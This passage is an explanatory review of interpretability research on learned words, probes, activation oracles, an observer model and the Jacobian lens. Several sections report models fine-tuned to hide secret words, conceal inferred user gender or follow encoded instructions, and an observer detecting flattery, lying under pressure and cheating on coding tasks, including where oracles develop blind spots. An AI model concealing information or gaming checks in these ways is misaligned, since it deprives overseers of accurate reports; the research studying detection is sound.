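| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
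| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

With the simplest loss, the learned words closed 70% of the gap on average instead of 92%, and the word for frequent use of "like" closed only 30%.

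A description should match the effect of the learned word, even when that effect is below 100%. The description for long answers did about as well as the word, although neither made Gemma's answers as long as the training examples. The description for wrong answers had a much stronger effect than the word. Such overshoots raise the average for descriptions, which would be 78% if scores were capped at 100%.

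Even a correct description may not close the whole gap. Park and colleagues trained two words on Mistral 7B, one for answers of under 50 words and one for answers suited to schoolchildren. They also gave the original model the instruction they had used to generate the training examples. That instruction is as accurate a description as anyone could write, and it closed 94.8% of the gap for short answers and 85.7% for child-friendly ones. Scores like these are a better target for a model's own description than 100%.

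### Why the description of "like" failed

Gemma gave twelve replies about the new word for frequent use of "like", and none identified that use as the word's main feature. Gemma listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone" as synonyms, and described the answers as focusing on individual elements. Yet many of the replies were full of "like". Gemini then wrote an instruction from these replies, asking for a solitary, slightly awkward tone and fillers such as "like".

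Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini responded to Gemma's writing style. If so, even the 32% partly reflects that style rather than Gemma's own account. Deleting every "like" from the replies before giving them to Gemini would show how much the account contributes.

The synonyms may come from the embedding's starting point, which for this word was "single". The words for flattery, refusal and wrong answers also started from "single", and their synonyms included "unique", "element" and "small". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". Asking for an "accurate" answer, without the learned word, closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so the 36% for "exact" is only a small improvement. Researchers could separate the effect of training from that of the starting word by training each word from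 several unrelated starting words and keeping only what the descriptions have in common.

Park and colleagues' results suggest that the starting word doesn't always dominate the model's answer. They started two new words from "general", one for short answers and one for child-friendly answers, but Mistral's synonyms fitted the learned behaviours. It listed "brief" and "succinct" for the first, and "childlike" and "simple" for the second. They didn't test these synonyms by using them in place of the new words.

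### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word trained on single-sentence answers, and one of the ten was "lack". According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers had hoped for something like "concise" and at first took this as a negative result. They then tested the synonym by adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions. Gemma's tiramisu recipe consisted of little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat.", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

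The effect also appeared in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word. The same request lowered its median response length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models.

The rest of the request can't explain why "lack" shortened Gemma's answers, because the same request with "record", another of Gemma's synonyms for single-sentence answers, still produced 42.8 sentences on average. But "lack" closed only about 65% of the gap, while the more ordinary "statement" closed 86%. Gemma and Gemini are both Google models and may have learned the association from similar data, so testing other companies' models would show how widely it is shared. The researchers themselves judged "lack" unintuitive, but some people might take a request for a "lack answer" to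 mean that most of the usual content should be missing.

The blog post adds that explicitly asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone as "lack" or the learned word. If so, the learned word picked up something from the examples besides the single-sentence property the researchers chose, and "lack" captures it. People listing candidate properties would probably have included brevity but not "lack".

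### What a passing score leaves open

The difference in tone didn't affect the results for single-sentence answers, because the researchers counted only sentences. Passing the test therefore shows that a description is enough to produce the measured behaviour, but the description may omit everything else the word does.

A description can also pass the test by producing a different behaviour that scores well. The training examples for the learned word for wrong answers came from a model told to make its answers factually wrong or fatally flawed. The description instead tells the model to reply with random words or strings of characters and to avoid complete sentences. Another model scored the answers for incorrectness, giving those produced with the description 9.3 out of 10 and those produced with the learned word 7.8. A random string is an incorrect answer, but a user would notice it at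 once, unlike a plausible false statement.

Running all seven measures on every word and its description would reveal some of these differences. If the flattery word also made answers longer but its description didn't, the description would be incomplete even if it scored perfectly on flattery. People could also read pairs of answers, one produced with the word and one with the description, and try to tell which is which.

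A failing score is ambiguous too, because a description may be correct but hard for the model to use. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave models three examples of XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. Adding the name "XOR" raised accuracy substantially more than adding a correct description of the operation. If "XOR" had been a learned word, the correct description would have scored too low in plug-in evaluation. For the rarer operation XNOR, which outputs 1 when the bits match, neither the name nor the description helped. Berthon and colleagues suggest that models learn a procedure for a word only if they see the word often enough in training.

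The position paper acknowledges that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what happens inside a model. It counts a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful. By that standard, "lack" succeeds. However, several expressions shorten Gemma's answers, and the test can't establish which of them, if any, the learned word "means".

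### More complicated behaviours

All seven behaviours are easy to state in English, so the researchers knew what a good description would contain. The method would be most useful for behaviours that nobody knows how to describe. Hewitt and colleagues did train a word for one such behaviour, which is giving answers that Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. With the word, 67% of Gemma's answers met this criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But their plug-in results cover only the seven simple behaviours. According to the blog post, the conditions under which self-verbalization works are unknown, and it is an open question whether it is less likely for tasks that depend less on particular words.

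### Changing the request or the model

A learned word may work less well outside the sentence it was trained in. Hewitt and colleagues trained some words only with the request "Give me a blick answer". Averaged over five behaviours, these words closed 101% of the gap with that request, 75% with other wordings and 52% when a request combined two learned words. Training with sixteen wordings, some of them negated, raised the 75% to 96% and the 52% to 76%, though these words also received about ten times as much training. Park and colleagues had a similar problem with combinations. Their word for child-friendly answers closed 69% of the gap alone but 23% when combined with their word for short answers.

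A model that can produce a behaviour on request may not be able to recognise it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether two Qwen models could use a learned word as a name for a behaviour, by asking them whether an answer showed the behaviour and which of two answers showed more of it. When the word had been trained only through requests, the models failed this test in 11 of 12 combinations of model, behaviour and training method. When it had been trained on questions such as "Does this trajectory contain blick?", they passed in 17 of 18 runs.

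The models in this test were not Gemma and were not asked for descriptions, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier ones. But describing a word probably requires some ability to recognise what it applies to, and training through requests alone may not teach that ability. Adding recognition questions might therefore improve self-verbalization. The questions never state the behaviour in English, so any description would still come from the model.

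Africa and Holmes also obtained a synonym that makes sense to people, "careless". They got it by training a word on reckless advice about extreme sports and asking a larger Qwen model for synonyms. When they asked the original model for "a careless answer", the danger score of its advice rose to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model that is allowed to produce learned words may describe them using words that don't exist. Hewitt and colleagues prevented their model from producing learned words, but Park and colleagues did not, and Mistral sometimes described its child-friendly word with terms such as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". It explained "poornessily" as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues think these terms were failed attempts to produce the learned word itself, which had rarely appeared in the answers Mistral saw, but they also call the explanation possible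 evidence that the model combines familiar word parts. Using "poornessily" in a request would test whether it has any effect.

### Learning a word from its definition

Self-verbalization starts with a learned behaviour and produces a description of it. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) tried to go from definitions to behaviour. They replaced a term with a new token in a set of definitions, then trained only that token's embedding to make the definitions more probable. They used Llama 3.1 8B and gave it no examples of the behaviour.

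One token came from 20 paragraphs that define hallucinations. Sastre and Rosá then asked the model 1,000 factual questions under different instructions:

| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the new token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% |
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
| Do not generate the new token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| Do not generate "hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% |

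The token changed the hallucination rate in the expected direction. But telling the model not to generate it also removed many correct answers, so 45% of attempted answers were correct, compared with 47% without an instruction. The model declined to answer more often but didn't get better at identifying the answers it would get wrong. The ordinary word "hallucinations" had a similar effect, so this experiment can't show that the token added anything to what the model already associated with the word.

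Llama did recast more often when given the token for "recasting" than when given the technique's name. Recasting is a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. When the prompt named the technique, Llama recast 17% of the sentences that contained mistakes and explicitly corrected most of the others. It recast 62% with the token and 94% with all the definitions in the prompt. However, the definitions also led it to "correct" 90% of the sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 54% for the token.

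Sastre and Rosá also invented a landmark in Montevideo, the Austral Tower, and trained a token on a 35-page article about it. The model then consistently treated the Austral Tower as a famous tower associated with Montevideo, and could joke about it and draw analogies with it. But the model often made up names, dates and heights instead of giving the ones in the article. With a token trained on the article about the Eiffel Tower, the model answered accurately, because it had already learned those facts and the token only had to point to them.

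A model's description of a learned word may likewise get the general theme right but invent the details. If researchers test only whether the description evokes a famous tower in Montevideo, a description that gives the wrong height will still pass. They therefore need to check each claim separately.

### Testing a description of a wug

A researcher could adapt plug-in evaluation to a nonce word that a prompt explains, without training anything:

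1. Give the model "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla." and ask it to describe wugs without naming an animal.
2. Start a new conversation in which the description replaces the first sentence.
3. Ask the same audit questions in both conversations and compare the answers.

If the model says that wugs are endangered in the original conversation but not in the new one, its description left out this unsupported property. If it says so only in the new conversation, the description introduced it.

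Agreement would be harder to interpret, because a model given "a large rodent with a flat tail that builds dams" can work out that a wug is a beaver and fill in the other properties itself. The description would pass even though it mentions only three properties. To prevent this, the researcher could define the wug by a combination of properties that no known animal has.

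## Reading inferred properties from internal activations

A model can infer something about a wug without mentioning it in an answer or in its description of the word, but the inference may still be visible in the model's activations. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but Gurnee and colleagues read it from the model's middle layers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in those layers, the model answered "6".

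Researchers could look for unstated properties of a wug in the same way. But methods for reading activations sometimes indicate a property that the model hasn't inferred (a false positive) or miss one that it has (a false negative).

### Training a probe on familiar animals

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. It needs many examples, and few animals have flat tails, so "can swim" is a more practical property to start with:

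1. Choose many animals that clearly can or can't swim, and write several sentences about each.
2. Run the model on the sentences and record the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the animal's name, at one chosen layer.
3. Train the probe on most of the animals and test it on the rest.
4. Give the model "A wug is a beaver. Yesterday I saw a wug" and apply the probe to the second "wug".

The first "wug" is the wrong place to look, because the activation there can't depend on "beaver", which comes later.

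A typical probe computes

$$p(\text{swims}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and training determines $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$.

An activation contains thousands of numbers, which may be enough for the probe to memorise which animals are swimmers. A control task measures how well a probe can score by memorising alone. The researcher gives each animal a random label, "A" or "B", keeps it the same in every sentence, and trains a second, identical probe to predict it. The researcher then tests both probes on new sentences about the same animals. Because the labels are random, the control probe can succeed only by recognising each animal. If it scores 90% and the swimming probe scores 95%, memorising could explain most of the result. If the control probe scores only 55% and the swimming probe still scores 95%, the swimming probe is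 probably detecting something that swimmers have in common.

Memorising is also a risk when a probe's examples come from different models. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret. A probe identified the hidden word from a copy's activations almost perfectly, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the word. But the training and test examples came from the same 20 copies, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the probe may have recognised the copy instead of the word. Testing the probe on copies that supplied no training examples would show which it recognises.

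A probe for whether wugs swim could give a false positive because the word "beaver" is nearby. "A wug ran away from a beaver" doesn't suggest that wugs swim. If the probe's output is as high after this sentence as after "A wug is a beaver", the probe is detecting an association between beavers and swimming. The probe could give a false negative if the model represents the properties of newly defined words differently from those of familiar ones, or infers them only at a later token than the one probed.

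Waal and Cassani used a probe of this kind when they fitted a regression for valence to real words and applied it to nonce words. But they tested what a word's form suggests, so their result doesn't show how well a probe would detect properties inherited from a definition.

### When a decodable property has no effect

A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about a property, but not that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. They could read "Spanish" from the activations about equally often in both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on that representation.

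To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers therefore have to change the activation and see whether the output changes, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with distributed alignment search. With a probe, they can remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}}{|\mathbf{w}|^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

The probe then gives the same output for every input, because $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}'$ is always 0. Suppose the model normally includes a pond when it plans an enclosure for wugs. If the pond disappears after this change, but not after removing a random direction, the probe's direction probably affects the plan. If the pond remains, the model may not use the information, or it may have the same information at another token or layer.

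### Activation oracles

Each new property needs a new probe. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with additional training for this task. Researchers use it as follows:

1. Run the model under study on a prompt and record its activations at one layer.
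2. Write a question for the oracle, such as "Can this animal swim?", with one placeholder token for each recorded activation.
3. While the oracle processes the question, add the recorded activations to its own activations at the placeholders.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a recorded activation and $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, the new activation is

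$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + |\mathbf{h}_i|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{|\mathbf{v}_i|}$$

The formula gives the added vector the same length as the oracle's own. Karvonen and colleagues made this change after the oracle's second layer. They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the text before or after the tokens that produced the activations |
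| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive |
| Instructions | 64,000 | Answer questions about the model's instructions, such as what tone to use |

For three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B), the training activations came from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model. The main tests used activations from the middle layer of these three. Claude Haiku 3.5 also had an oracle, with a slightly different design.

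The oracles trained only on activations from the original models. Karvonen and colleagues then used them, without further training, on copies that other fine-tuning had taught to hide something:

- Copies of Gemma gave hints about a secret word that never appeared in their training data. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.
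- Other copies of Gemma adapted their answers to the user's gender but denied knowing it. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time.
- A copy of Llama followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind.

The copies of Gemma had to infer their secrets from many training examples, much as GPT-3.5 inferred the identity of City 50337. The oracle could therefore sometimes report a conclusion that the training data didn't state and the model wouldn't reveal. However, a method that needs no access to activations beat the oracle on one of the three tests. That method had the model continue text that began with words like "The secret is".

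The researchers also tested models fine-tuned on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the original and fine-tuned models a harmless request for a joke, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and gave the oracle the difference. Another model used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. Its guesses scored about 2 out of 5, the score for naming the subject but missing that the advice was bad. An earlier method did about as well but needed tuning for each task.

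### Reading facts about invented people

Of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the one most like a nonce-word test used 100 invented people, each with a country and favourites such as a food, a sport and a board game. The names were ordinary, such as "Maria Silva", but the researchers shuffled the facts so that a name gave no clue to them. They fine-tuned a model on 500 texts about each person, then gave it only "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food.

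The open models' oracles answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with 5% for copies without oracle training. Claude's oracle reached 35%. The fine-tuned open models answered over 80% correctly when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of what the models could answer. On yes-or-no questions, however, the fine-tuned models scored only about 55%, close to guessing, and the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the models they were reading.

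The training texts stated all these facts, so the test measures how well an oracle reads learned facts, not inferred ones. The dataset's designers also described a version with entirely fictional entities, which would be closer to a wug, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't use it.

An oracle can produce a false positive by making the inference itself. It is a copy of the model under study, so it has also learned that beavers swim. If the activation at "wug" contains only "beaver", the oracle can still answer that the animal swims, even if the model under study never inferred this. To check for this, a researcher could fine-tune the model under study to treat beavers as unable to swim and leave the oracle unchanged. If the oracle still answers that the animal swims, the answer probably comes from what the oracle itself learned about beavers. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles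 often guess wrongly because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

### An oracle that overlooks one word

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a fine-tuned model's own activations can create a blind spot, though one might expect it to help the oracle read that model. For each of five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"), they fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints and two to refuse attempts to extract the word. They then trained one oracle on each copy's activations and one on the original model's.

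To test the oracles, they collected activations from the copies' replies to five kinds of prompt, such as a request for a hint or a question about something unrelated. Each oracle had to name the hidden word. For the hint-giving copies whose fine-tuning consisted only of the word game, the results were:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
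| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles did worse on the copies that refused, and the differences between them were smaller.

Each oracle's blind spot was the word it had trained on. When the researchers made new copies that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

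The missing word was still present inside the oracle at layer 33, where a probe identified it far more often than the 20% expected from guessing, but the oracle's output layer ranked it low. One plausible explanation is that nearly every activation in training carried a trace of "leaf" while the correct answers were about other things, so the oracle learned to ignore that trace.

Removing the oracle's additional training from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability more than removing it from any other range. The researchers added the activations at layer 18, so these are also the first layers that process them, which may partly explain the result.

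The paper is also unclear about which model the oracles started from. One part describes an oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, but the training details describe an addition to the original Qwen3-8B. A copy of a model trained never to write "leaf" might have inherited that restriction, which would explain the blind spot even if the activations had no effect. Starting every oracle from the original model would rule out this explanation.

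An oracle trained on conversations that all mention wugs could similarly fail to report that a wug is a beaver. Before relying on a negative answer, a researcher should put a known property into the prompt and check that the oracle reports it. In this study, the oracle trained on the original model was also the better choice for the hint-giving copies.

### A trained observer

An activation oracle receives recorded activations without the rest of the conversation. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives Qwen3.6-27B an "observer" role, which answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and, by contrast with an activation oracle, has access to the whole conversation. Its training included predicting what the assistant would do, and the correct answers were based on the assistant's actual replies.

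The researchers compared several ways of detecting behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. They report the AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random case with the behaviour than to a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages over five evaluations were:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant given the same training, without a separate role | 0.877 |
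| Assistant given general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

The activation oracle did only slightly better than a direct question and worse than a model that read the transcript. This comparison covers one oracle for one model, so other oracles might do better.

Two other models that the researchers trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that sharing weights with the assistant helps. But the model that read transcripts didn't share those weights either, and it scored 0.828 without being trained on that data, so something else must also have lowered the two scores.

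None of the evaluations involved an invented word. If a researcher asked the observer whether the assistant would treat wugs as swimmers, it could infer the answer from the definition in the prompt, as an oracle might. The observer's prediction is easier to check, though. A "yes" is a false positive if the assistant repeatedly plans enclosures without water, and a "no" is a false negative if it repeatedly adds ponds.

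### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" with a method called the Jacobian lens, which doesn't require training another model. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how small changes in an activation affect the model's final-layer vectors at the same token and later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. The lens then converts an activation into a ranking of the whole vocabulary:

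$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h})\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The activation tends to make the model output the tokens ranked near the top, now or later. The researchers call such a representation verbalizable. At any position, about 25 tokens are typically active in this way, and together account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

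This small part has a large effect on reasoning. In 50 prompts like the one about the spider, the researchers replaced the unspoken step with another of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time, and Haiku 4.5 did so 54% of the time.

They also compared the lens with directions like those a probe finds. For each unspoken step, such as "China", they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the steps. They split the resulting direction into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation in the direction, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the verbalizable part from changing in response. A probe could therefore succeed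 mainly by detecting information that has little influence on the answer.

The main experiments used Anthropic's own Claude models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on an open model.

### Inferences that never become verbalizable

A model can use a property that the lens doesn't show. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it had to track the current line's length. It broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked Claude how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

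Similarly, when a sentence needed an adjective next, Claude supplied one, although "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when Claude was asked which part of speech would come next. A model might use "blork" correctly as a verb with an object while the lens shows nothing about verbs, so an empty reading is poor evidence that the model has inferred nothing about a new word.

These results also suggest that a question can make a property verbalizable. To find out whether a model has already inferred that wugs swim, a researcher should read the model's activations while it plans the enclosure, before anyone mentions swimming.

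The lens can miss properties for other reasons too. It was built for single tokens, so it can show "flat" and "tail" but not "flat tail" as one property. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly meaningless. It may also show only a few of a wug's properties at a time. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that many of the 25 active tokens are redundant, and that further analyses found only about six distinct ideas.

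The lens can produce false positives by showing words that are only associated with the input. After Claude had read the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "ocean" and "submarine", none of which is a property of sharks. "Dam" might likewise appear after "A wug is a beaver", even if the model has inferred nothing about what wugs build. The lens also doesn't show which thing a property belongs to. If "tail" appears after a prompt about a wug and a dax, it could refer to either. One could test whether the model uses the "beaver" representation to answer by replacing it with "gorilla" in the activations at "wug", then asking which animal has a flat tail.

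Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with blended words is closer to a test of an unfamiliar word than their other experiments described here. They mixed the embeddings of two country names in different proportions and put the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. A nonce word that resembles two familiar words might similarly take on the properties of one instead of a mixture of both. Unlike these blends, however, nonce words usually consist of several tokens, and a definition in the prompt could change the outcome.
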